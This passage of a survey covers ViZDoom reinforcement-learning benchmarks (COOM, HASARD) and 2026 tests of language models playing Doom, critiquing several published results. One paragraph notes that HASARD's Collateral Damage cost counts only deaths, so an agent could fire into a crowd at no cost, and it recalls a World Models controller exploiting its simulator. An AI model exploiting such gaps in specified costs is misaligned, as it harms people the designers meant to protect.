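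The forgetting score is especially misleading on COC. A-GEM's score falls from 0.84 on CO8 to 0.11 on COC, but its performance on COC is only 0.02, so it had learned almost nothing that it could forget. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with a baseline in its experiments. Even PackNet, which has the best COC score, barely learned the tasks while training on them. COC therefore tests learning from rare rewards more than it tests memory.

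Pitfall had the highest forgetting of any task, averaging 0.38 across the methods, but it also came first, so the agent had seven later tasks in which to forget it. Tomilin and colleagues used a fixed order because random orders would have needed many more runs, so the effect of a task's difficulty cannot be separated from that of its position.

### The cost of remembering

Perfect Memory, one of the methods in COOM, keeps all the old experience and continues training on it to prevent forgetting. It scored 0.89 on both four-task sequences, close to PackNet's 0.92 and 0.87. On CD4, however, it used more than 500 GB of memory, compared with about 35 GB for most methods, and took about 25 hours instead of 16 or 17. Tomilin and colleagues left it out of the eight-task experiments because it would have needed too much memory.

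PackNet avoids this problem but reserves part of the network for each task, so it requires a rough count of the tasks in advance. COOM's standard setup suits it well because the sequences are short, the agent is always given the identity of the current task, and the network has a separate set of outputs for each task. When the tasks shared one set of outputs, PackNet's score on CO8 fell to 0.68, ClonEx-SAC's to 0.79 and L2's to 0.28.

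Adding an LSTM, the kind of memory Arnold used, had more drastic effects. On CO8, PackNet scored 0.83 with an LSTM and A-GEM improved from 0.30 to 0.48, but ClonEx-SAC, L2, MAS and VCL all dropped to 0.02 or less. Apparently, a network design that works for one task can fail when the network has to learn eight.

COOM isolates an agent's ability to keep old skills while learning new ones, under favourable conditions. The agent knows when the task changes, and tasks never change gradually. The final score does not measure how well an agent handles an unfamiliar level, because the agent has already trained on every task in the test. Neither COOM nor LevDoom tests transfer to or from another game, which *Player-1* examined in 2026 with agents trained on synthetic games.

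### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who study altered surroundings in ViZDoom often make their own tests instead of using LevDoom. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) uses a room with one set of wall textures for training and another for testing. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trains deathmatch agents on a single map and uses two other maps and alternative textures for comparison. Both test much the same thing as LevDoom, but their scores can't be compared with LevDoom results or with each other.

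COOM seems to have served mainly as a reference point. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it with other benchmarks and concludes that no single benchmark is ideal. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) also cites it. *MEAL* (2025), a later benchmark with the same first author, notes that COOM lacks automatically generated levels, adjustable difficulty and a way to run the game on a graphics card. The best methods already score near 0.9 on CO8 and CD8, so a new method has little room to do better except on COC.

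## HASARD: measuring safety as well as score

LevDoom and COOM measure how well an agent does its task, but not the harm it causes. An agent that clears a room with rockets gets the same score whether or not bystanders die. HASARD, which Tomilin and colleagues built on ViZDoom in 2025, measures harm separately. The agent earns a reward for progress and incurs a cost for harm, and its average cost per episode should stay within the task's budget.

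| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons to the starting zone | Carrying too much weight | 50 |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items on platforms surrounded by lava | Standing in lava | 50 |
| Remedy Rush | Picking up health items | Picking up harmful items | 5 |
| Collateral Damage | Killing hostile targets with rockets | Killing neutral characters | 5 |
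| Precipice Plunge | Climbing down into a cave | Damage from falls | 50 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Blowing up barrels | Harming creatures near the blast | 5 |

The costs have different units, so a budget of 50 is not ten times as lenient as a budget of 5.

Each task has three levels, and the higher ones add new difficulties, such as platforms that change position in Volcanic Venture and lights that sometimes go out in Remedy Rush. In Precipice Plunge, the advantage of ignoring fall damage grows with the level. An agent that ignores it earns 243, 325 and 487 points at the three levels, while a human player who stays within the budget earns 243, 226 and 105.

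### The constrained problem

Researchers call this kind of task constrained reinforcement learning. The aim is to find a policy π that solves

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is the discount factor, d is the budget, and E is the average over the episodes that π produces. Published scores are usually plain totals per episode, without the discount.

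An alternative to a budget is to subtract the cost from the reward. The designer then has to decide in advance how many health items offset one poisoning, and the penalty can easily be too small or too large, as Arnold's developers found when they penalised the agent for using ammunition. A budget avoids that choice, but the training algorithm has to find a suitable penalty.

### A penalty weight that moves

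The Lagrangian method does this with a penalty weight, λ, which it adjusts during training. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the program calculates the average cost, C.
2. The program adjusts the policy to increase reward − λ × cost.
3. It updates the weight by λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η sets the size of the step.

The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is 5 and the agent can choose between two policies. The fast one earns 40 at a cost of 15, and the careful one earns 20 at a cost of 3. With η = 0.05, training goes like this:

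| Round | λ | Fast: 40 − 15λ | Careful: 20 − 3λ | Better policy | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 20 | Fast | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 32.5 | 18.5 | Fast | +0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 | Fast | +0.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 10 | 14 | Careful | −0.1 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 | Careful | −0.1 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 16 | 15.2 | Fast | +0.5 |

From then on, five careful rounds follow every fast one. The average cost is (5 × 3 + 15)/6 = 5, exactly the budget, although each fast round's cost is three times the budget.

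A real network changes gradually instead of jumping between two policies, but the weight can still swing. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) likened the ordinary update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error. They damped the swings by adding terms for the current error and the trend in the cost.

The step size matters too. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that an oscillating λ visibly disturbed learning, and that results depended on how fast λ changed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that training was stable when the step size was small enough. Its method updated λ from the costs of actual episodes, because a network's estimates of future cost were too biased for the agent to learn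 safe behaviour.

### Reward and cost together

HASARD's baselines all build on PPO, the method behind Sample Factory's agents, and differ in how they treat cost:

- **PPO** ignores it.
- **PPOCost** subtracts it from the reward.
- **PPOLag** uses the Lagrangian method.
- **PPOPID** uses the damped version by Stooke and colleagues.
- **PPOSauté** adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes.
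- **P3O** adds a penalty when the agent exceeds the budget.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the averages from HASARD's archived runs. At Level 1 they are as follows, with reward before the slash and cost after it:

| Method | Armament Burden | Volcanic Venture | Remedy Rush | Collateral Damage | Precipice Plunge | Detonator's Dilemma |
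|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| PPO | 9.7 / 109.3 | 51.6 / 172.9 | 50.8 / 52.4 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 243.4 / 475.6 | 29.7 / 14.3 |
| PPOCost | 5.5 / 3.7 | 30.7 / 5.4 | 28.2 / 6.8 | 68.7 / 24.0 | 237.7 / 0.7 | 27.6 / 8.5 |
| PPOLag | 7.5 / 52.4 | 42.4 / 52.0 | 36.4 / 5.3 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 147.2 / 45.0 | 21.5 / 5.6 |
| PPOPID | 9.0 / 49.8 | 45.2 / 50.5 | 38.2 / 4.9 | 43.3 / 5.0 | 231.5 / 43.9 | 26.5 / 5.3 |
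| PPOSauté | 2.3 / 32.9 | 32.7 / 62.0 | 20.5 / 9.2 | 26.1 / 7.1 | 241.4 / 424.4 | 28.7 / 8.8 |
| P3O | 8.6 / 40.7 | 43.6 / 46.1 | 37.9 / 4.8 | 46.5 / 6.0 | 242.5 / 176.4 | 29.6 / 6.6 |

PPO earns the highest reward in all six tasks. It also exceeds every budget, by a factor of two in Armament Burden and ten in Remedy Rush.

Agents that earn similar rewards can also differ greatly in safety. In Detonator's Dilemma, PPO and P3O earn nearly the same reward, but P3O causes less than half the harm. In Precipice Plunge, PPOCost earns 2% less reward than PPO and avoids almost all the fall damage. Safety reduces reward far more at Level 3 of that task, where PPO earns 487 points with 18 times the permitted fall damage, while PPOPID stays just within the limit and earns 54.

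A simple pass or fail against the budget can also mislead. PPOPID's average cost exceeds the budget in nine of the 18 combinations of task and level, but never by more than 5%. A method that steers towards the budget will land slightly above it about half the time. PPOLag exceeds the budget in 15 of the 18 and earns less reward than PPOPID in every one, so PPOPID's damping seems to help both reward and cost.

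PPOCost's fixed penalty can be too strong in one task and too weak in another. In Remedy Rush at Levels 2 and 3, PPOCost earns 0.01 points with almost no safety cost, so the agent has learned to pick up almost nothing. In Detonator's Dilemma at Level 2, it earns slightly more than PPO, but its safety cost is three times the budget.

### Averages of runs that failed

The archive holds only three runs for most methods, although Tomilin and colleagues describe five. With so few runs, one failed run can distort an average. PPOCost's average of 5.5 points in Armament Burden has a standard deviation of 7.7, which would result if one run earned about 16.4 and the other two earned nothing. The costs are also consistent with one run at 11 and two at zero. The successful run would then have earned far more than any other baseline in the table, at less than a quarter of the permitted cost.

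PPO's average of 4.2 at Level 2 of the same task is also consistent with two runs at 6.4 and one at zero. An agent that is free to ignore costs could still behave like a careful one, so its best possible score can't be lower. When PPO scores below constrained methods, as it does here, training has failed to find a good policy.

More runs would help, and Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured by how much in *CRAX*, a newer safety benchmark with the same first author as HASARD. It uses simulated robots instead of Doom because the whole simulation can run on a graphics card. The 95% confidence interval around an average score extended about 40% either way with three runs and 22% with five. Further runs narrowed it only slowly.

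### Soft and hard constraints

HASARD's budgets are soft constraints, which limit the average cost per episode. An agent in Detonator's Dilemma meets its budget of 5 if nine episodes have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 50. Limiting only the average may be acceptable when the cost represents wear on a machine, but hardly when it represents injuries to people.

Tomilin and colleagues also tested hard constraints, under which the agent should incur no cost. The Lagrangian method is poorly suited to this because the average cost can never fall below a budget of zero, so λ rises after every violation and never comes down. If some accidents are unavoidable while the agent is learning, the penalty eventually outweighs any reward, and standing still becomes the best policy.

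A success rate can be much lower when it counts only episodes without violations. In *RT-Safe*, a test by Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), eight vision-language models walked through a simulated city. They reached their destination in 94.4% of episodes, but did so without a collision, hazard or traffic violation in only 0.7%.

On the hardest setting, pausing the city during each decision cut collisions from 40.7 to 3.3 per episode, although the share of episodes in which the models arrived hardly changed. The models' instructions also differed between the two modes, so timing may not explain the whole gap. But about 84% of the real-time collisions happened while the models were deciding, and these could not have happened during a pause. A cost measured in ViZDoom's synchronous mode likewise leaves out any harm that a slow agent would suffer or cause while the game ran on.

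A low final cost also does not mean that the agent learned safely. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues added up the violations over the whole of training. On one task, where a humanoid robot has to keep to a speed limit, three of the four constrained methods in this comparison broke the limit before learning a policy that respected it. P3O learned fastest on average and broke the limits most. Such violations do no harm in a video game, but they would matter for a robot that learned in a real building.

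### Easier images and easier levels

An agent may pick up poison because it can't tell the bottle from a health kit, or because it hasn't learned to avoid poison. To help separate perception from decision-making, Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents with depth information and with segmented images, in which the program marks out the objects. Both are privileged information, so these scores belong in a separate ranking. If an agent improves with segmented images, recognising objects was part of its difficulty. If it doesn't, better object recognition alone would probably not make it safer.

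CRAX allows a similar comparison on a larger scale, because its robots can work from either camera images or exact sensor readings. On five of its eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, including PPO, which had no safety limit to meet. On the other three, every method earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with sensor readings, and less still with an external camera. Working from images also made the safety limits harder to meet.

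Another way to make learning easier is to start training on Level 1 and move up. Tomilin and colleagues describe HASARD's levels as an implicit curriculum, much like the increasingly strong bots that F1 trained against. The 2026 experiments in CRAX suggest that the benefit depends on the task. Tomilin and colleagues compared training split equally among three levels with the same amount of training on Level 3 alone. The curriculum helped in a walking task with hazards on the path and in one with a low ceiling. It also helped most methods with a robot arm, but it did not help when a robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles.

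They also tried training an agent without limits and adding the limits afterwards. With the robot arm, all but one of the methods then failed to get back under the budget. Apparently, an agent that has learned a fast and harmful way to do a task can be hard to retrain.

### Better than a human player, in some tasks

The strongest published results on HASARD come from Yu and colleagues' own method, PPO-SDLA, in November 2026. It replaces the step-by-step update of λ with a small optimisation problem that the program solves afresh after each batch. The penalty switches on when

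c + m > d

where c is the average cost and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with high reward. If every episode costs the same, m equals c, and the penalty starts at half the budget. It also starts early if the most successful episodes are the most harmful ones, which is where an agent is likely to be heading.

Yu and colleagues report that PPO-SDLA stayed within the budget in all 18 settings, with the highest reward of any method that did so. In Remedy Rush at Level 3, it earned 26.2 points, compared with 13.5 for PPOPID. Its perfect safety record is partly due to the penalty starting early, since its costs ranged from 6% to 93% of the budget. PPOPID might also have stayed within the budget in every setting with a slightly lower target. Yu and colleagues also compared their method with a penalty that always starts at half the budget. Their method exceeded the limit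 much less often, but they tested this on simulated robots, not in Doom.

HASARD also includes scores from human play, averaged over ten episodes. PPO-SDLA earned more than the human in six of the 18 settings, and in four of those its cost was lower too:

| Setting | Human: reward / cost | PPO-SDLA: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden, Level 1 | 18.6 / 42.8 | 19.5 / 12.8 |
| Collateral Damage, Level 1 | 42.3 / 4.1 | 44.0 / 3.0 |
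| Precipice Plunge, Level 1 | 243.1 / 46.9 | 243.3 / 43.1 |
| Remedy Rush, Level 2 | 34.7 / 1.2 | 44.0 / 4.7 |
| Collateral Damage, Level 2 | 17.3 / 3.1 | 31.1 / 4.4 |
| Collateral Damage, Level 3 | 16.4 / 5.0 | 17.6 / 3.5 |

Several of these leads are too small to mean much after ten episodes. The clearest lead is in Collateral Damage at Level 2, where the agent scored almost twice as much as the human. In Remedy Rush, the human used only a quarter of the permitted cost, so a less cautious player might have matched the agent. Humans scored much higher than the agent in other tasks, with 37.1 points to 20.8 in Detonator's Dilemma at Level 3 and 9.0 to 2.9 in Armament Burden.

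Method rankings may not carry over to other benchmarks. PPOLag usually went slightly over the safety limit in HASARD, but it was the safest method in CRAX. It stayed within the limit in 96% of CRAX settings, though it rarely earned the highest reward. Ordinary tuning can also matter more than the choice of safety method. In one CRAX task, changing a single PPO setting raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 points to about 81.

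### Harm that someone has listed

All of these scores depend on costs the designers defined. In Collateral Damage, the cost counts neutral characters who are killed but not those who are only wounded. An agent could therefore fire into a crowd and incur no cost as long as everyone survived. Nobody has reported an agent doing this, but training does not discourage it, just as nothing stopped the controller in *World Models* from making simulated fireballs disappear.

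A low cost in HASARD is good evidence that an agent can learn to respect a limit while pursuing a conflicting goal, but not that it has any general idea of harm. During training, the agent receives a cost whenever it picks up poison, so it only has to learn which images come before that signal. To test whether it recognises harm that nobody specified, researchers could leave one kind of damage out of the training costs and count it only in the final test. They could also change the appearance of the neutral characters, as LevDoom does with monsters, and see whether the agent still spares them.

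However, many real limits can be listed in advance, such as a maximum load or a speed limit, and HASARD tests the right skill for these. Tomilin and colleagues argue in CRAX that stating such a limit directly is often easier than designing a reward that produces the same behaviour. PPOCost's results in Remedy Rush support this argument, because a plausible penalty for poison produced an agent that also stopped collecting medicine.

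## Language models playing from text: a 2026 test

Nearly all the agents described so far learned by playing Doom or from recordings of people playing it. A language model can attempt the game without that practice if a program describes the screen to it and prompts it to choose a button. An early attempt, de Wynter's *Will GPT-4 Run DOOM?* (2024), used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. One described each screenshot, and the other read the description and chose a key.

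GPT-4 played the first level of the original game, not a ViZDoom scenario, ten times with each of four prompts. The simplest prompt contained only the recent history. The others added a written walkthrough, a planner that broke the walkthrough into smaller steps, or advice from three other copies of GPT-4. GPT-4 never finished the level. With the planner it once entered the last room and died immediately, and with the advisers it once reached that room's door and turned back. It opened doors and returned fire, but it aimed badly, walked into acid and lost track of enemies that left the screen.

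Each step took about a minute, so the game evidently waited for every answer. De Wynter concluded that the system was not ready for real-time play. Later tests with faster models have handled the delay in very different ways, which affects what their scores mean.

### A small network against four language models

Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026), in *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, compared four general language models with a network of 1.3 million weights that they trained to imitate Golchinfar's play. ViZDoom recorded 31,645 frames of Golchinfar playing Defend the Center, one every four tics. The paper describes this as about two hours of play, but at that rate the frames cover only one hour of game time.

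A program converted each image into a grid of 40 by 25 characters, which the players received instead of the picture. Blanks and dots stood for dark areas, and symbols such as # and @ for bright ones. A second grid, taken from ViZDoom's depth buffer, gave the distance to whatever each character showed. The screen doesn't give these distances directly, so the scores aren't comparable with those of agents that play from the screen. The players could shoot, turn left or right and move forward, whereas the standard scenario has no forward button.

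The network outputs a probability for each of the four actions, and hand-written rules turn these into button presses. The program always takes the most probable action. It also shoots if the probability of shooting is more than 75% of the highest probability, and it can add a compatible second movement if that movement's probability is above 15%.

The second threshold is lower than it looks. In training, a key the human pressed had a score of 0.85 and every other key 0.05. With one key pressed, the formula in the paper converts these scores into target probabilities of

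e^0.85 / (e^0.85 + 3e^0.05) ≈ 0.43 for the pressed key, and 0.19 for each of the others

A network that matched its targets perfectly would thus give an unpressed turn key a probability of 19%, and the program would add a turn to a plain step forward. The rules probably account for some of the combined actions, which made up 62% of all actions.

The main results were as follows. Survival in seconds and kills per minute are calculated from the published averages:

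| Player | Episodes | Average decisions survived | In game time | Total kills | Kills per minute alive | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 10 | 388 | 44 s | 178 | 24 | 0.031 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 104 | 12 s | 0 | 0 | 0.65 s |
| Nemotron-120B | 5 | 88 | 10 s | 3 | 3.6 | 8.9 s |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 87 | 10 s | 2 | 4.0 | 13.3 s |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 10 | 81 | 9 s | 8 | 5.2 | 0.92 s |

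The small network made 178 kills in ten episodes, while the four language models made a combined 13 kills in 28 episodes. Per episode, the small network made 38 times as many kills. Luck cannot explain such a large difference, even though Qwen played only three episodes.

A player's kill total depends on how long it survives and how fast it kills. The small network survived almost five times as long as Gemini Flash Lite, the best of the four, and killed almost five times as fast while alive.

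The network also survived about as long as the human whose recorded play it was trained on. The recordings cover at least 80 episodes, so the human lasted at most 396 decisions on average, and the network lasted 388. Golchinfar and colleagues report no kill count for the human. They also report no score for a player that presses buttons at random or does nothing, so it is unclear whether the language models did better than chance.

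### Decision delay

The game did not run while the language models were deciding, so delay does not explain their failure. Golchinfar and colleagues nevertheless attribute the failure partly to delay. They argue that an enemy ten metres away comes three to five metres closer before a model answers, and that it can cross the whole arena before Nemotron does.

The game almost certainly did not keep running while Nemotron chose its actions. In the study, Nemotron averaged 88 decisions per episode at 8.9 seconds each, or about 13 minutes in total, but an episode lasts at most 60 seconds of game time. If the game had kept running, Nemotron could have made no more than seven decisions per episode.

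Reading the 88 "steps" as game time instead of the number of answers doesn't fit the results either. Qwen's longest episode lasted 109 steps, or 12.5 seconds of game time, while its average decision took 13.3 seconds. On this reading, Qwen would usually have died before giving its first answer, yet it made two kills in three episodes.

The paper's "real-time pacing" came from a command that makes the program sleep between frames. This slows a fast player to normal speed but does not advance the game while a slow player is thinking. The program also collected rewards through ViZDoom's ordinary command for pressing buttons, and in synchronous mode the game advances only when the program uses that command.

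Delay therefore cannot explain why the language models died after about ten seconds of game time. The small network's speed is still a practical advantage, though the kill totals don't measure it. The network takes 31 milliseconds to make a decision that covers 114 milliseconds of play, so it could play in real time.

### One decision every 20 tics

Golchinfar and colleagues also ran a "fair" mode, meant to give the language models more time. Each decision lasted 20 tics, or 0.57 seconds, instead of four tics:

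| Player | Survival, 4 tics per decision | Survival, 20 tics | Kills per episode, 4 tics | Kills per episode, 20 tics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 44 s | 19 s | 17.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 s | 17 s | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron-120B | 10 s | 8 s | 0.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10 s | 9 s | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 9 s | 9 s | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the game waited in both modes, the change only made control coarser and did not give any model more time to choose an action. The results are consistent with this. Three of the language models survived about as long as before, while the small network's kills fell from 178 to ten.

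With 20 tics per decision, the small network made ten kills and Gemini Flash Lite made five. By the estimate used for the competition results, luck alone would typically shift that gap by √15 ≈ 4 kills, so the small network may not have been better at killing in this mode. Most of its advantage in the main test depended on fine control at the pace of its training data. The language models had the same fine control there but could not use it.

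### The 74% survival rate

The paper also reports that the small network survived the full minute in 74% of episodes. That figure can't be right, because the network played ten episodes and the percentage must be a multiple of 10. It probably comes from the network's average survival of 388 out of 525 decisions, or 73.9%, which measures how much of an episode the network completed on average rather than how often it lasted the full minute.

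At most seven of the ten episodes can have reached the end, because eight full episodes would add up to 8 × 525 = 4,200 decisions, more than the 3,880 the network survived in total. At least one episode did reach the end, since the maximum was 525.

### Training, text and a missing goal

The small network was trained on this scenario with the same display settings, while the language models played it zero-shot, with no worked example in the prompt. The result is good evidence that a small network trained for one task can beat much larger general models that have had no training on it. It doesn't show how the large models would perform with the same 31,645 examples.

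Evidence from other games suggests that training matters more than size. *APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on 45 browser-game tasks, pausing the game for every decision. Without further training, the model succeeded in 16% of attempts. A Qwen model with about a hundredth of the weights reached 57.8% on the same tasks after further training.

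The text input may also have held the language models back. Golchinfar and colleagues argue that it favoured the models, because text is the input they process best, but they also blame it for the low scores. Language models read text in chunks that can merge several characters, so a row of dots may become a single unit and the columns of the picture no longer line up. The small network avoided this problem by reading one character at a time. All four language models could have taken the screenshot directly, but the researchers did not test this.

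*ROAR*, the multiplayer shooter benchmark from October 2026, includes a test comparing text with images as input. The text gives game data, such as the ammunition left, rather than pictures made of text characters. In the single-player level, with the game waiting for the model, Gemini-3.1 Pro scored 0.31 out of 1 from text alone, 0.72 from the image alone and 0.93 from both. Its shooting accuracy across the levels in this test was 11% with text and 79% with images.

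Another weak point is that the prompt names the game, explains the two grids and lists the actions, but doesn't mention enemies, kills or any other goal. Golchinfar and colleagues acknowledge this. Because more than 60% of GPT-4o-mini's actions were turns, they suggest that it fell back on self-preservation. However, turning on the spot doesn't move a player out of an enemy's way, and a model with no clear goal might produce the same actions. Repeating the test with one more sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to kill as many monsters as possible, would help show which explanation is right.

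Finally, the study tested small or mid-sized models. Google and OpenAI had much stronger ones in 2026, including Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both of which played in ROAR. The low scores of Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini are therefore weak evidence about what the stronger models could do in Doom.

### Doom II with a goal, images and pauses

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) removed several of these problems. It gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the raw screen of Doom II and a long prompt that stated the goal, described the enemies and explained how to open doors, aim and turn a corner. The models could also keep notes from one step to the next.

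In the main version of the benchmark, the game keeps running while the model decides, whereas VideoGameBench Lite pauses it. Comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much delay hurts performance, although the Lite version also supplied five recent frames at each step, which may have helped.

All seven models scored 0% on Doom II in both versions, but a model earns points only for completing a level. The first of the 30 levels is worth 0.81%. Zhang and colleagues also estimated each model's progress by hand, matching its furthest point to a recorded human playthrough about four hours long. The first level takes about two minutes in that recording.

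With the game running, every model got about as far as the human had in 18 to 25 seconds. With pauses, Claude Sonnet 3.7 advanced from the human's 19-second point to the 50-second point, and GPT-4o from 18 to 35 seconds. None of the other five gained more than about seven seconds. The estimates come from a single run per model, so the individual gains could be luck. Still, no model finished the first level even with pauses, which suggests that delay was not the main obstacle.

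Zhang and colleagues saw other causes. One model fired all its ammunition at a dead enemy that it had identified as alive. When GPT-4o reached a new area, it overwrote its notes, including its record of where it had been, and then walked back and forth between the same places. The researchers completed the first level through the same interface, seeing only the latest frame and waiting at least half a second for each action, so the interface was not the cause.

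These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. *Claude Plays DOOM* (Skyforest, 2026) describes an August 2026 demonstration of a Claude Sonnet model playing with some help. In this project, by Andrea Ricci, the game advances a few frames at a time and then waits for the model. The model navigates corridors, opens doors, shoots enemies and describes the scene mostly accurately.

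Skyforest writes that the model has only the information a human player would get, but also mentions distance readings across the field of view and a text map of where the model has been. The distance readings are privileged information. The article has no scores, so the demonstration can't be compared with the other tests.

### Real-time play in ROAR

ROAR measures the effect of delay more directly than any of the Doom tests, though in a different game. In its single-player level, the agent has five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire at it. The game either waits for each answer or moves on at a fixed interval of 250 or 40 milliseconds. If no new answer has arrived by the next step, the agent does nothing. Each score is an average over 20 episodes:

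| Player | Typical time per decision | Game waits | Step every 250 ms | Step every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Rule-based bot | Under 0.001 s | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Random actions | Under 0.001 s | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited for each model to respond. When the game advanced every 250 milliseconds, the weaker but faster Qwen overtook it, and a simple rule-based bot beat both. The same models can therefore rank in opposite orders in synchronous and real-time tests.

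Qwen's result is also relevant to the Doom study, which tested a model of the same name and size. With images, a stated task and its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen scored about as well as the rule-based bot and clearly better than random when the game paused for its response. The way the Doom study presented the game may therefore explain much of why Qwen got only two kills in Defend the Center. But collecting coins is a different task from shooting monsters, and only a rerun in Doom could confirm this.

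Gemini and Qwen are different models, so comparing them can't separate the effect of delay from that of ability. To isolate the effect of delay, the ROAR team tested Qwen alone with artificial delays at the 250-millisecond setting. Its single-player score fell from 0.31 with no added delay to 0.28 with a quarter of a second, 0.21 with one second and 0.14 with three. The model and its input stayed the same, so the delay must have caused the drop.

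Part of the drop came from idleness. With three seconds of added delay, Qwen acted on 8% of the game's steps, compared with 74% without it. Its decisions were also out of date when they arrived. If the rule had been to repeat the last action instead of doing nothing, the same delay might have caused a larger or smaller drop.

Response times also depend on hardware and connections. The ROAR team ran Qwen on its own graphics card and reached Gemini and GPT-5.4 over the internet. A faster service could raise a model's real-time score without improving its decisions.

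### Thinking while Doom runs on

Bailo's *System Switch* (2026) combines a fast model with a slow one in ViZDoom to try to get around the delay. Every half second, the fast model reads a text summary of the game and picks a command, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, in about 29 milliseconds. A program carries the command out, so the models don't have to aim or steer. If the fast model's choice seems uncertain or it makes no progress, a larger model, Qwen3.6, makes a plan from the screen image while the game continues.

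Bailo cites the study by Golchinfar and colleagues as a result about real-time control, although the game in that study waited for each command. Both experiments ran ViZDoom in synchronous mode, but Bailo's program kept advancing the game at 35 tics per second and repeated the last command until a new one arrived. Synchronous mode therefore doesn't always mean that the game waits.

Bailo recorded 33 three-minute games on the first level of Freedoom 2, and none reached the exit. The plans took so long that, depending on the version, they began from a picture typically 4 to 29 seconds old. The table compares three versions that used the same fast model, with averages over three games each:

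| Version | Kills | Deaths | Map squares visited | Doors opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 11.0 | 0.7 | 77 | 5.3 |
| With plans from the large model | 14.3 | 1.3 | 83 | 8.0 |
| With a fixed order to explore in place of each plan | 10.7 | 2.7 | 83 | 9.7 |

Given a fixed instruction to explore, the agent covered as much ground as it did with the large model's plans and opened slightly more doors. The plans may have prevented some deaths, but three games per version are too few to be sure.

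Reasoning did help when time was unlimited. On 600 saved questions about which command to choose, Qwen3.6 matched a rule-based expert's answer 69% of the time with reasoning and 58% without it. However, the expert never recommends exploring, which was mostly what the agent needed to do in the games.

The plans also failed for reasons other than delay. In the three main versions with plans, 25 plans broke down, all at a closed door. The program's report included a suggestion to open the door, but the large model chose to do so only once. In 17 cases it decided that it needed a key. Bailo had told it that some doors in Doom are locked, which was useful on another game level, but the text summary did not show whether this door was locked. A faster model with the same information could make the same mistake.

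## Player-1 and ViZDoom-10: general game agents in 2026

General game agents fall between Doom specialists and language models that play from a text description without practice. Developers train them on recordings or simulations of many games, then test them on a game left out of training. ViZDoom is convenient for this test because it scores play automatically and can pause while a large model computes its next action.

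### Doom as an unseen game

Most earlier ViZDoom agents chose from a scenario's own list of buttons, so their outputs had no meaning in another game. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) agent uses a keyboard and mouse in every game. The researchers could therefore combine more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games with general text and images in one training set, from which they excluded ViZDoom.

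Recordings of human play are very repetitive. In over 90% of steps, the player does the same thing as in the step before, so a network can match most of the data by copying its own last action. To counter this, the researchers halved an action's weight in training each time it was repeated. A key held for ten steps then has a total weight of

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512 ≈ 2

which is only twice the weight of a single key press. The moments when a player changes course therefore matter more. In Minecraft combat tasks, this weighting raised the success rate from 14.5% to 22.2%.

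The ViZDoom test used four maps: Defend the Center, Defend the Line, and the two Battle mazes from IntelAct's experiments. A small version of Game-TARS earned higher average rewards than GPT-5, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro on almost all of them. The researchers also saw it peek around corners and dodge projectiles. This is good evidence that practice in other games helps in Doom. But a collection of 500 popular games probably includes other shooters, so Game-TARS may have already practiced games similar to Doom.

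*Game-TARS* also compares different amounts of reasoning. The agent scored 13.2 in Doom when it acted without reasoning, 11.5 when it reasoned only at key moments, and 7.2 when it reasoned before every action. In the number puzzle 2048, reasoning before every action raised its score from 445 to 986. *Game-TARS* attributes the drop in Doom partly to delay and partly to faulty reasoning, in which the agent wrongly decided that it had reached its goal and stopped. Faulty reasoning would lower the score even if the game paused while the agent reasoned.

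### GameWAM plans 16 actions and carries out eight

*GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four maps for a different kind of agent. Unlike GameNGen, which only generates frames, GameWAM learns to predict both upcoming frames and the actions a good player would take. It combines an existing video generator with 5 billion parameters and an action network with 1 billion.

Both parts learn by a method called flow matching. The training program mixes a recorded action x with random noise ε,

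x_σ = (1 − σ)x + σε

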